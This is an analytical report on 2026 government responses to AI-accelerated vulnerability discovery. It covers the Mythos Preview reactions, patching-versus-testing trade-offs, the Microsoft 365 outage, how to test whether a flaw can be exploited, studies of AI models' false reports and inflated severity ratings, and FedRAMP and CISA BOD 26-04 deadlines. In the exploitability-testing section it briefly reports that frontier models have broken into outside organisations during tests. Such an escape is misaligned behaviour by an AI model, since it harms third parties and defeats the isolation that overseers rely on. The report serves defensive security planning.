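Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reacted within days of the Mythos Preview announcement. Its president, Claudia Plattner, expected "upheavals" in how organisations deal with flaws, according to heise online's *Anthropic AI Mythos*. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026), a news article of 11 April, reports that BSI staff had not yet tested the model and relied on conversations with Anthropic's developers. The German warning was therefore not independent evidence of what the model could do, but the British institute's tests provided some within weeks.

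The bluntest scepticism came from Austria's national computer emergency response team. In a blog post of 1 June, CERT.at (2026) called Mythos "a genius PR stunt" to prepare for Anthropic's stock market flotation. The team accepts that models improved significantly between 2025 and 2026, that other developers' models are at a similar level, and that open-weight models are only a bit behind. It objects to the attention given to one product, and GPT-5.5's equal result on the British institute's simulated network supports that objection.

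France objects to the remedy. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cyber agency ANSSI, told a parliamentary committee on 13 May that AI was accelerating existing trends rather than making a total break with them. He described the threat as a high plateau, with about 1,360 incidents in each of 2024 and 2025, but expected a significant increase because of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). He argued that with perhaps 50,000 new flaws a year worldwide, correcting each one instantly was "illusory", and that organisations had to build systems that could tolerate flaws for a time. The trade column in Help Net Security has since put the 2026 total at over 95,000, which strengthens his argument.

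According to the hearing record, Strubel also said that attackers exploit about 30% of the flaws within 24 hours of publication, which would be 15,000 a year. That is far more than would be suggested by CISA's 2021 finding that attackers had ever exploited fewer than 4% of numbered flaws. At the same hearing, Antoine Valentin, a member of parliament, quoted a more plausible version from ANSSI's report: of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, they had exploited 29% on or before the day of publication. This figure describes how quickly attackers use the flaws they choose to exploit, and they do not exploit most flaws.

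CERT-EU, the emergency response team for the EU's institutions, took a more dramatic view in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, writing that AI "fundamentally breaks the traditional patch cycle". It cited a Google estimate that the mean time from disclosure to exploitation had fallen to minus seven days, and inferred that attackers typically exploit vulnerabilities before a patch exists.

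A mean cannot show what is typical. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws five days after disclosure and a fifth 55 days before it:

(5 + 5 + 5 + 5 − 55) ÷ 5 = −7 days

In this invented case, the mean is minus seven days, but prompt patching could have prevented four of the five attacks. Only defences that work without a patch, which Strubel wanted more of, would have helped against the fifth.

### Old advice at a new speed

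Cybersecurity Dive wrote that the June statement's recommendations "mirror what cybersecurity experts have been saying for decades". The signatories had conceded that the five actions are "not new, but are now urgent". Homeland Security Newswire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks* defended the actions, arguing that defenders can no longer wait weeks to install patches and that buying AI tools before investing in the basics would be a mistake.

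The basics are worth repeating because many organisations have still not applied them. Strubel told the French committee about small hydroelectric plants that anyone could reach over the internet, some with the unchanged default password "1-1-1-1". Valentin cited an ANSSI count of more than 6,200 systems in France that, at the end of 2025, still had flaws known since 2023 or 2024. An attacker does not need a frontier model to exploit any of these weaknesses. But if decades of advice did not persuade the systems' owners to fix them, another statement probably won't either, unless it changes who pays for the failure or who is held responsible for it. Australia's named executive is a modest attempt to make that change.

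The argument that only the speed has changed mostly holds for the June statement, but less so for the national advisories. Canada's preparation for long isolation goes well beyond faster maintenance. In its first advisory, on 9 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested installing all patches, whatever their severity ratings, because attackers can chain minor flaws together and the people who assign ratings may fall behind. Britain's NCSC, by contrast, advises ranking flaws and fixing the worst first on systems that cannot update automatically. Installing every patch is practical only where it takes almost no human work.

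Speed also changes how an organisation has to operate. ENISA describes an "authority gap" between the minutes an automated attack can take and the time a change advisory board, the committee that approves changes to a company's systems, needs to meet and decide. A team that is allowed to change a server only after a weekly meeting can't patch every day.

### How much testing to give up

The advisories agree that patches should go in sooner. They differ on what should give way.

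| Agency | Advice on speed | Advice on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 9 April | "Patch every day" mentality, with more frequent outage windows | Reconsider how much risk to accept when setting the test period |
| Singapore, 15 April | Treat high and critical flaws as urgent incidents, and automate installation where feasible | Streamline approval, but test compatibility beforehand in an isolated environment |
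| New Zealand, 23 April | Patch frequently, starting with systems exposed to the internet | None |
| Canada, undated | Check for patches daily, with more frequent outage windows | Accept more risk and shorten testing |
| Five Eyes, 22 June | Accelerate patching | None |

Singapore's approach may save more time than Canada's with less risk. If a patch arrives on Monday, passes its tests on Tuesday and waits for Friday's approval meeting, halving the test time, as Canada suggests, saves half a day, while approving the patch as soon as it passes, as Singapore suggests, saves three days. Canada's approach helps more where testing itself takes weeks, as it can with industrial equipment, but a bad patch can also do the most physical harm there.

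#### Patches that broke things

Recent Windows updates have given practitioners reason to worry. A Windows 11 security update in June stopped other programs from opening Word, Excel and other Office applications. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms issues in Windows 11 KB5094126 June 2026 update* (2026) lists accounting and dental software among the affected products. The update was mandatory, though staff could often avoid the fault by opening the document directly. In September Microsoft had to issue an emergency fix for a different month's update. HotHardware's *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos* reports that the faults in that update affected some businesses' remote desktops and virtual machines. A short trial on a few office computers might well have revealed either problem.

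Microsoft's July update shows the risk of delaying updates. It fixed 570 flaws, two of which attackers were already using, as Maruccia (2026) reported in *Microsoft's latest Patch Tuesday fixes 570 security bugs*. Microsoft delayed it for some Dell computers because a new component for managing USB-C connections clashed with a driver. Testing had worked, since Dell found the clash in a preview version in June, but the security fixes came in the same package as the component, so the owners of those computers had to wait for both. Vendors could ease the conflict between speed and stability by releasing security fixes separately from other changes, so that customers have less to test.

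#### Weighing the two risks

ENISA expects that providers of critical services may have to let software install patches without human approval, weighing the risk of a broken system against the "near-certainty of an AI-driven breach". For most flaws that overstates the danger. Of the 1,093 flaws in Microsoft's November updates, only one was known to be under attack by early December. A better comparison uses the risk for a particular system. A period of testing is worthwhile if

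reduction in the chance of an outage × cost of the outage > chance of a breach during the test × cost of the breach

Suppose, using invented figures, that five days of testing cuts the chance of a serious outage from 2% to 1%, and that such an outage would cost $100,000. The testing is worth $1,000. If a breach would cost $2 million, testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach in those five days is below 0.05%. An internet-facing server with a widely known flaw could easily exceed that threshold, while a machine deep inside the network might not. AI raises the chance of a breach, which pushes more systems over the threshold, but a hospital or power station can still have good reason to test because an outage there costs far more.

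A company can usually remove a faulty update or wait for a repair, but as Strubel pointed out to the French committee, it cannot get stolen data back. This favours installing updates quickly on systems that hold personal records, and cautiously on those that control machinery.

Smaller organisations may have no real choice. ENISA expects large organisations to establish dependable patching sooner than small ones, because the latter lack money and skills. *IA & cybersécurité*, by the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, warns that many organisations are already overloaded and cannot keep their systems up to date. Australia suggests organisations consider moving to software that a cloud provider runs and patches for them.

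### The Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft 365, the office suite that failed on 12 November, is one such cloud service. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* dates the active disruption from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 UTC the next day. Most affected users could not open their mailboxes, and some British police forces had trouble with email and online reporting.

The July update behind the outage was a fix for Microsoft's network gateways, the servers that pass users' traffic to the service. The fix contained a defect that caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for permission to use the same resource. Under heavy load, the waiting tasks used up the server's processor time and memory. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the tests missed the defect because Microsoft had concentrated on weaker machines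 with fewer processor cores, and the contention was worse on newer machines with more cores.

The defect did no visible harm until several conditions coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's systems had moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and messaging service, onto the gateways that also carried email. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service when North American traffic reached its daily peak. As each server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others and overloaded them. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. The Help Net Security column's claim that 80% of customers lost service appears to be a misreading of this figure.

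The outage is weak evidence against fast patching, because the fix was not rushed. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying that the company had rolled it out worldwide over several weeks without seeing any problem. Lamanna did not describe it as a security patch. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes. A longer test on the same weak machines would presumably have missed the defect again, while a short test on the newest servers with realistic traffic might have caught it.

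The case is better evidence about recovery. Installing an update on a few machines first is sensible, but it did not help here because those machines would have worked normally. Microsoft also could not undo the change quickly, because its usual tools could not reverse a defect that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update, then take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. Organisations that shorten their testing because they expect to be able to reverse a patch should check that they still can months later, after other changes have been made.

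The Outlook outage also complicates Australia's advice to let cloud providers do the patching. Microsoft's customers could not have tested, postponed or removed the July fix, and they all depended on Microsoft to contain the failure. A safeguard meant to stop the failure from spreading between parts of the network did not work. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones and change how traffic moves between them, so that a fault in one zone is less likely to bring down the others.

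## Testing whether a flaw can be exploited

Exploitability testing means checking whether an attacker could reach a reported flaw and use it on a particular system. Organisations need this check because every update carries some risk of an outage, and an AI tool's list of flaws does not show which ones an attacker could use against them. Some of the reports are false. Others describe real flaws in code that the organisation never runs or that an attacker cannot reach, or flaws that another control, such as a filter in front of the server, already prevents attackers from using.

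Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre used frontier AI to search public source code and found about 400 flaws. According to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, staff already knew about some of them and had contained them with other controls. Public source code does not show everything that protects the running service, so teams need to check whether a flaw found there can be exploited.

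### The test, step by step

Suppose an AI tool reads the code of a hospital's booking website. It reports that the component that opens uploaded documents mishandles certain files, and that an attacker could use this to take over the server.

The tester first confirms that the flaw exists by reading the code and checking that it behaves as the report describes. The quality of the writing no longer helps much in judging a report. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of research, observes that well-written reports often used to reflect careful analysis, but that inexperienced or malicious people can now generate them with AI. A model can also present a flaw as new when developers have already fixed it without announcing the fix, and there may be no public record to contradict the report.

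A real defect may not affect security. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) count a defect as a security flaw only if an attacker can reach it and doing so has a security consequence. A defect that lets a stranger's file crash the booking site is a security flaw, while one triggered only by a badly written internal settings file is an ordinary bug.

Next, the tester checks whether the hospital runs the affected code. A software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, shows whether the website includes the document reader and which version it has. It does not show whether the site ever uses the faulty part.

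The tester then looks for a path from an attacker to the flaw. Some systems have no connection to the internet but still process data that came from it. The hospital's document reader, for example, might run on an internal server that nobody outside can connect to, but still receive every file that a patient uploads. FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government, would call the flaw "internet-reachable" under its rules, *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026). If the hospital installs a filter that stops the dangerous files before they reach the server, the flaw no longer counts as reachable.

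If there is a path, the tester tries to reproduce the effect on an isolated copy of the system, with invented patient records and no route to live machines. The copy must actually be isolated, because frontier models have broken into outside organisations during tests. It also needs the same settings and protections as the original, because a missing filter could make a harmless flaw look dangerous. The tester should stop at the mildest effect that shows the flaw can be exploited, such as a crash.

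A failed attempt to exploit a flaw is weaker evidence than a successful one, which strongly suggests that attackers could exploit it too. Where one tester fails, a more skilled person or a better model might succeed. Mythos Preview, for example, exploited Windows flaws that Microsoft had thought attackers were less likely to exploit.

The tester must also judge how much damage an attacker could do. An attacker who takes over a server that stores only appointment times does less harm than one who can move on from the server to read medical records. FedRAMP has cloud providers rate the harm on a five-step scale, from minimal effects on the agencies that use the service to a debilitating effect on more than one of them. It also advises providers to consider how a flaw might combine with others they know about.

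Finally, the tester records the decision and the reasons for it. If the hospital postpones the repair because a filter blocks the attack, the record should name the filter. Otherwise, somebody may remove the filter a year later without realising that the flaw is still there.

The whole test can take hours, so it makes little sense when a patch will install automatically overnight. It is most useful for flaws that are expensive to fix, systems that cannot update automatically, and code the organisation wrote itself, which nobody else will patch.

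### How accurately AI models check and rank flaws

AI can do some of this checking, and several studies have measured how well. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of a model and the software that operates it on about 150 files from a real product. The product's flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not recall them from published reports. Each model searched for flaws, then reviewed its own findings in a separate session. For two runs of each combination, the researchers merged duplicates, had the remaining findings reviewed independently, and tried to demonstrate the flaws in isolation.

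They calculated the error rate as follows:

false-report rate = (false + uncertain + unproven reports) ÷ all reports the model kept

For security flaws, the rate ranged from 5.5% for a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5% for Minimax-M3. The rate could overstate how often the models were wrong, because some of the uncertain and unproven reports may describe real flaws. But these reports had already passed the model's own review, so a team that skipped that review would probably see more errors.

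The self-review also discarded real findings. Of 1,232 reports that the models explicitly rejected, the researchers judged 680 to be correct. Some of these rejections were harmless, because a model often rejected one copy of a finding and kept another. After the researchers removed duplicates, the models had kept 3,979 correct findings and lost 455, or about one in ten. These totals count a flaw once for each combination that found it. A hospital that relied on the self-review would have a shorter list to check, but the list would omit some real flaws.

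More information did not reliably make the models more accurate. When the researchers replaced a minimal prompt with a detailed one and added a map of how parts of the program connect, GPT-5.5's false-report rate fell from 10.0% to 5.3%, but GLM-5.1's rose from 13.3% to 29.4%. The test covered only one product and two runs, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. A team would do better to test a tool on its own code than to pick one from a published ranking.

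#### False alarms in ordinary code

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) instead measured the share of harmless code samples that a model wrongly called vulnerable. This share was 15% to 46% for frontier models and 9.7% for a specialised security model. The published scores imply that about half of all the samples were vulnerable, a far higher proportion than in ordinary software.

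That difference has a large effect on the number of false alarms. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which ten are vulnerable, and a model wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones:

990 × 0.15 ≈ 149 false alarms

Even if the model finds all ten real flaws, about 94% of its reports are false. Tools like the one Galea Curmi and Wilde used, which first narrow the search and then investigate each suspected flaw, can avoid many of these false reports.

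#### Ranking too high

Models also tend to exaggerate how serious a flaw is. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform where outside researchers report flaws to software makers. The study used four kinds of prompt to get severity ratings from the models, and compared these with the full CVSS assessment that the vendor and researcher had already agreed on for each flaw.

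Every combination of model and prompt rated at least 45% of the reports too high. In the worst case, 42% of the ratings were wrong by two or more levels, for example "critical" instead of "medium". When the prompt included a few worked examples, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. A likely reason is that the researchers who write the reports use persuasive phrases such as "could lead to remote code execution", and the models do not discount this language when rating severity.

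*Prompting the Priorities*, an earlier study from 2025, compared models' SSVC decisions with those in CISA's public assessments and also found that all the models tended to choose actions that were too urgent. Only Gemini gave more right answers than wrong ones, but it also put off a disproportionate number of flaws that needed faster action. Galea Curmi and Wilde likewise report that maintainers usually considered the models' severity ratings too high, partly because the models lacked information about some of the controls that would limit the damage.

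Exaggeration makes a backlog harder to manage. In the earlier invented example, a team that could fix 400 flaws a month received 900, of which it could safely put off 540. If an AI ranking wrongly marks 45% of those 540 as urgent, the team has 603 "urgent" flaws a month instead of 360. Because it can fix only 400, some of the truly urgent flaws will wait behind ones it could have put off.

The British trial offers one way to reduce such errors. One team passed findings through six stages in which AI agents challenged each other's conclusions. In one case, an agent lowered the priority of a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. A person then checked every line and confirmed whether the service was exposed. The UK Government concluded that agents produce possible findings "far faster than humans can validate them", so even with good filtering, human checking limits the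 pace.

### What the British and New Zealand agencies ask

The British and New Zealand NCSCs advise organisations to prepare for this work before they start looking for flaws. The British NCSC's *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026) appeared on 11 May, ten days after its patch-wave warning. NCSC New Zealand's guidance for network defenders, *Frontier AI* (2026), followed on 18 June. The table draws on that guidance and on Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

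| Subject | Britain | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Decide what the search is for, and know how the organisation patches everything it develops or uses | Have people who know security or the system in question guide the search (no named owner) |
| Data exposure | Consider leaks, how long the supplier keeps data, where a hosted model runs and whose laws apply | Check whether source code or other sensitive information will go to the supplier, and whether laws and policies allow it |
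| Validation | Use both AI and human review | Filter out false positives, with experienced staff checking the results |
| Ability to fix | Have a process to manage, rank and fix findings | Have the same kind of process, and fix root causes and whole classes of flaw |

The British agency is more sceptical about starting at all. It warns that finding flaws can make an organisation less secure if nobody is ready to deal with them. Staff might spend their time on a long list of doubtful findings and neglect flaws that attackers already use, or an intruder might steal the list.

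The NCSC compared three figures for 2025 to show how few flaws become real threats, Digital Watch reports. More than 40,000 flaws received CVE numbers, CISA's KEV catalog recorded about 400 newly exploited flaws, and about 40 of those were zero-days when attackers first used them. The comparison is rough, because some of the 400 may have received their CVE numbers in earlier years and the catalog misses attacks that nobody noticed. It still supports the NCSC's view that most organisations gain more from patching known flaws and controlling access than from hunting for zero-days. Organisations that do use AI should start with the systems they expose to the outside world.

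The simplest way to use a strong model is to send it the code, which makes it easy to overlook the risk of a leak. The British government largely avoided this risk in its trial by scanning code it had already published. It plans to include private code in the next phase, where a leak would matter more. A company that wants to scan private code could run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it would then have to secure those machines and might get weaker results.

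To limit what the AI can do, NCSC New Zealand advises running the model in a sandbox (an environment isolated from other systems) and using an account with only the permissions it needs. Ideally, the model should have access only to a test or development system, so that a mistake while checking a flaw cannot disrupt the live service.

Fixing root causes, as the agency advises, also reduces testing. If ten findings come from one missing check in shared code, a single repair can remove all ten, and the team doesn't have to test each separately. But no list of findings will include every flaw, so the agency tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in and to watch for suspicious behaviour.

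The New Zealand guidance does not say who decides that a flaw can wait, although a tester, a system's manager and an executive could easily disagree. Australia's advice to name an accountable executive would settle who answers for the result, but not who makes the daily decisions.

### FedRAMP's default

FedRAMP can enforce its rules because a cloud provider that loses its certification may lose government customers. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make the new evaluation rules mandatory in June 2027, but moved the deadline up to 7 December 2026 after CISA issued its June 2026 directive. Until 7 March 2027, providers that do not yet comply can keep their certification under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of providers that still do not comply.

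The rules require providers to evaluate each flaw in the context of their own service. They must determine whether an attacker could reach it from the internet and whether it is likely to be exploitable, and estimate the harm to government customers. FedRAMP accepts that most flaws found by conventional scanners are unlikely to be exploitable. The rules only recommend checking for false positives, but the compulsory exploitability check should also filter them out.

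The rule on automation adds a default. Providers must assume that attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw unless they have evidence that proves otherwise. CISA's directive requires agencies to assess automation but, according to FedRAMP, does not go this far. The default matters when the evidence is missing:

| What the provider knows | Without a default | Under FedRAMP's rule |
|---|---|---|
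| Attackers can automate the exploit | Automatable | Automatable |
| Nothing either way | The analyst decides | Automatable |
| Evidence shows that they cannot | Not automatable | Not automatable |

The middle row is probably the most common for a newly published flaw. Without a default, an analyst might give the flaw a lower priority because nobody has seen an automated attack. FedRAMP's rule allows this only with a positive reason, such as proof that every attack requires a person to obtain a different secret by hand. This is sensible when models can write exploits in hours, because the absence of an automated attack today is weak evidence that there won't be one next week. Analysts may also need to recheck evidence that was convincing a year ago.

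The default will lead providers to treat some flaws as more dangerous than they are, adding to the exaggeration that AI rankings already produce. FedRAMP partly offsets this by letting providers handle related flaws together. Providers can also block the path to a flaw, which may remove the need for an immediate full repair.

Providers can also avoid the default because it applies only to automation. They can still conclude that a flaw is not likely to be exploitable at all, and FedRAMP does not prescribe a method for reaching that conclusion. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against a provider's certification, but such a misjudgement may come to light only after an attack. Agencies may be able to catch one earlier, because providers must report at least monthly whether each flaw is reachable and likely exploitable. An agency could question a provider that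 almost never finds an exploitable flaw.

FedRAMP recommends that providers complete the evaluation within seven days of detecting a flaw for class B services, five days for class C and two days for class D. Those times cover only the evaluation. CISA's directive sets the deadlines for repairing flaws that attackers are already using.

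## The American three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered American federal agencies to fix their most dangerous flaws within three days. Federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The order also lets agencies leave many lesser flaws unfixed until they next upgrade the affected system.

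The order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), binds civilian executive-branch agencies. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that contractors who run systems for those agencies must follow the directive only if their contracts require it, but that agencies must review those contracts and decide what to change. The directive also covers cloud services, and the agency that uses them is responsible for meeting the deadlines. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls this "unusually onerous" for services that already have FedRAMP certification, because it undercuts much of the reason for certifying cloud providers.

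### Why CISA replaced its older rules

The directive revoked two earlier ones. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered internet-facing systems and made CVSS scores the main basis for deciding what to fix first. BOD 22-01, from 2021, gave agencies two weeks to fix most flaws in the KEV catalog and six months to fix older ones. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, points out that those deadlines were the same wherever the flaw was, so a flaw on an isolated machine had to be fixed as quickly as the same flaw on a public website. CISA occasionally set a shorter deadline for a particular flaw. Tod Beardsley, who formerly ran the KEV section at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, called these exceptions "always a little mysterious".

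CISA gave AI as a reason for the change. The directive cautiously says that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Chris Butera, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity, was firmer on a call with reporters. He said defenders could not take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. The directive followed an executive order on AI that President Trump signed the week before.

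CISA had firmer evidence that organisations were patching too slowly. In a blog post quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, Butera and Jonathan Spring, a technical adviser at CISA, cited Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one fully rose to 43 days. The security company Qualys contributed to Verizon's analysis, drawing on more than a billion anonymised repair records from four editions of the report.

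The 43-day figure presumably leaves out flaws that organisations never finished fixing. If nearly three-quarters of the flaws were still not fully fixed, the median for all flaws would be much longer. The figures also cover organisations in general, most of which had no legal deadline, so they cannot show how far federal agencies were from being able to patch in three days.

### Four questions about each flaw

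An agency works out the deadline for each flaw on each asset by answering four yes-or-no questions. An asset is any piece of hardware or software in the agency's systems.

| Question | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Can untrusted people reach the asset over a public network? | The agency |
| Is the flaw in the KEV catalog? | CISA |
| Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it? | CISA |
| Does the exploit give total control, rather than partial control? | CISA |

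CISA publishes its three answers for every flaw that has a CVE number. It leaves the first question to each agency, which knows where it has installed the software and who can connect to it. Under CERT/CC's definitions, whether a server counts as exposed depends on whether strangers can reach it over the internet, regardless of whether it is in the agency's basement or rented in the cloud.

The questions come from SSVC, the decision tree that CISA already used, but unlike CISA's earlier version, they don't cover how much essential services depend on the product or what harm the public could suffer. A flaw therefore has the same deadline on a system that pays pensions as on an equally exposed one that lists job vacancies. This is crude, but it makes the decision simple enough to automate. The deadlines are maximums, so an agency can still fix the pension system first.

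### Sixteen combinations and five outcomes

The four answers can combine in 16 ways. The table below is based on CERT/CC's decision table for agencies implementing the directive. DePinto and Wang's *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* matches that table for every combination. "Triage" means forensic triage, a quick check for signs that someone compromised the system before the agency patched it.

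| | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In KEV, exposed** | 3 days + triage | 3 days | 3 days + triage | 14 days |
| **In KEV, not exposed** | 3 days + triage | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| **Not in KEV, exposed** | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| **Not in KEV, not exposed** | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

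Three or more "yes" answers always mean a three-day deadline. With fewer, the deadline depends on which answers are "yes". A KEV listing alone means 14 days, while public exposure or automation alone means 60. A flaw whose only "yes" is total control can wait until the asset's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

The condition for forensic triage is more complicated:

triage = in KEV and total control and (exposed or automatable)

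Several published summaries simplify this condition. Tenable lists triage as required for every KEV flaw that gives attackers total control, but such a flaw needs no triage if the machine is unexposed and the exploit cannot be automated. The law firm Wiley Rein's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), mentions triage only for flaws with four "yes" answers. An agency that relied on the alert would miss the other two combinations that require triage.

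#### One flaw in three situations

Suppose the flaw in the file-transfer server from the earlier example gives attackers total control, and they can automate the attack. If the server is on the internet and the flaw is in the KEV catalog, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also carry out triage.

Suppose the agency takes the server off the internet, so that only its own staff can reach it. Inside Privacy notes that such a step can change the deadline, but here it doesn't, because three answers are still "yes". This is sensible, because an attacker may have broken in before the agency disconnected the server, or may already be able to reach it from elsewhere in the network.

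The rule is harder to justify when attackers cannot automate the exploit. In that case, an agency that disconnects the server has 14 days instead of three and no longer has to carry out triage, even though an intruder could have got in beforehand. The agency should still check for signs of an intrusion.

In the third situation, the server is on the internet but nobody is known to have exploited the automatable flaw. The agency still has only three days, but it doesn't have to look for an intruder. If it takes the server off the internet, it has 60 days.

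#### What AI could change

None of the four questions mentions AI, but AI could change the answer to the one about automation. Changing that answer from "no" to "yes" while the others stay the same shortens the deadline in six of the eight possible cases. For example, the deadline for an exposed flaw that gives total control but is not in the catalog drops from 14 days to three.

Agencies could therefore face many more three-day deadlines, even without new flaws, if models learned to carry out attacks that used to need a person. CISA would first have to notice the change and update its answers, whereas FedRAMP's default for cloud providers does not depend on anyone noticing.

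### Checking for an intruder

CISA requires triage because installing a patch generally does not remove an attacker who has already used the flaw, according to its announcement, which HSToday reprinted as *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. BOD 22-01 did not require triage.

The guidance that CISA released with the directive recommends a schedule for the three days, counted from the moment a flaw enters the KEV catalog. Inside Privacy sets out the steps:

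| Hours after listing | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires triage, call in the response team, and set up communications that do not depend on systems the attacker may control |
| 2–24 | Save evidence, especially data in memory that disappears when a machine is switched off, and then install the patch |
| 6–24 | Start containing the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the attacker |
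| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines, hidden ways back in, and signs of stolen data |
| 48–72 | Report what happened, what staff did about it and what should follow |

Agencies collect evidence before patching because installing a patch often requires a restart, which clears the machine's memory. This order conflicts with advice from Britain's NCSC to turn on automatic updates wherever possible. An automatic update fixes the flaw sooner but may erase the best record of an attack. An agency could reduce the conflict by having software copy the memory of its most exposed servers before each restart.

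IANS Research says the directive is vague about what triage must include, and expects most agencies to search their logs for known traces of an attack. It advises them to prepare for deeper investigations too, and to consider training staff. Tenable argues that agencies should treat triage as routine because most exploited flaws give attackers total control. Tenable has a product to sell, but if that premise is right, its conclusion follows from the table, because three of the four combinations with a KEV listing and total control require triage.

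A more serious weakness is that the duty begins only when CISA lists the flaw. According to ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software before Oracle released a fix on 10 June. CISA listed the flaw on 12 June. An agency that patched on 11 June would have acted before CISA required it to, but if it then considered the matter closed, it could have missed an intruder who got in earlier that month.

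### The trial at one large agency

Before issuing the directive, CISA applied its four questions to the flaws at one large, unnamed civilian agency. About 1% fell into the three-day group, and over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Federal News Network and CyberScoop both report that CISA had analysed only this agency, though AFCEA presents the figures as covering federal agencies generally.

The percentages refer to "vulnerability instances", in Tenable's wording. An instance is one flaw on one asset, so the same flaw on 500 laptops counts 500 times. For an agency with 100,000 instances, the trial's proportions would give:

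| Deadline | Share | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 1% | About 1,000 |
| 14 or 60 days | Up to about 39% | Up to about 39,000 |
| Next upgrade | Over 60% | Over 60,000 |

The difficulty of fixing 1,000 instances in three days depends on which machines they are on. If they are two flaws on 500 identical laptops, a central tool can install one update on all of them. Three days could be very short for instances spread over hundreds of different servers, whose owners each have their own reasons not to restart them. The trial counted how many flaws fell into each group but did not measure whether anyone could fix them in time.

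The proportions may also differ elsewhere. A small agency that offers most of its services online would probably have a larger share of exposed assets, and so a larger share of urgent flaws. If 3% of flaws were urgent instead of 1%, an agency with 100,000 instances would have 3,000 to fix in three days.

Butera hoped that the directive would "not require additional work", because agencies could spend the time saved on minor flaws fixing dangerous ones. The 60% figure may overstate the time saved. The flaws that can wait are neither exposed to the internet nor in the KEV catalog, so neither of the old directives set a deadline for them. Agencies save time only if their own policies required them to fix these flaws sooner. Delaying a fix also saves no time if the same update repairs an urgent flaw.

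### From June to December

Agencies had to immediately begin revising their policies for managing flaws. They had 60 days, until 9 August, to update their procedures, and 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. By then they must also be able to continuously identify and label every asset that outsiders can reach. Agencies that do not report automatically to CISA's monitoring dashboard must submit this information every seven days in a machine-readable form.

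CISA started using three-day deadlines long before December. ENKVA counted five additions to the KEV catalog between 11 and 16 June. Four had three-day deadlines, including the PeopleSoft flaw and one in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices. The Ivanti flaw let a stranger take complete control. The fifth addition, a flaw in Cisco software for managing networks, had a two-week deadline. An attacker had to log in before exploiting it, which makes attacks harder to automate.

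The deadlines count calendar days. CISA listed the Ivanti flaw on a Thursday and set the deadline for Sunday, so an agency whose specialists work only on weekdays had two working days. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that in October CISA again gave agencies only days to deal with exploited flaws, this time in the programming language PHP.

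Agencies had some practice before June. According to runZero, CISA had already set three-day deadlines for 31 KEV flaws when it issued the directive. But this does not show that agencies met those deadlines, and there are signs that some were not ready. IANS Research reports that many had blocked the internet addresses CISA uses to scan their systems for flaws. An agency might do this to keep out unwanted traffic, but it also hides exposed machines from CISA. The directive requires agencies to unblock the addresses at once.

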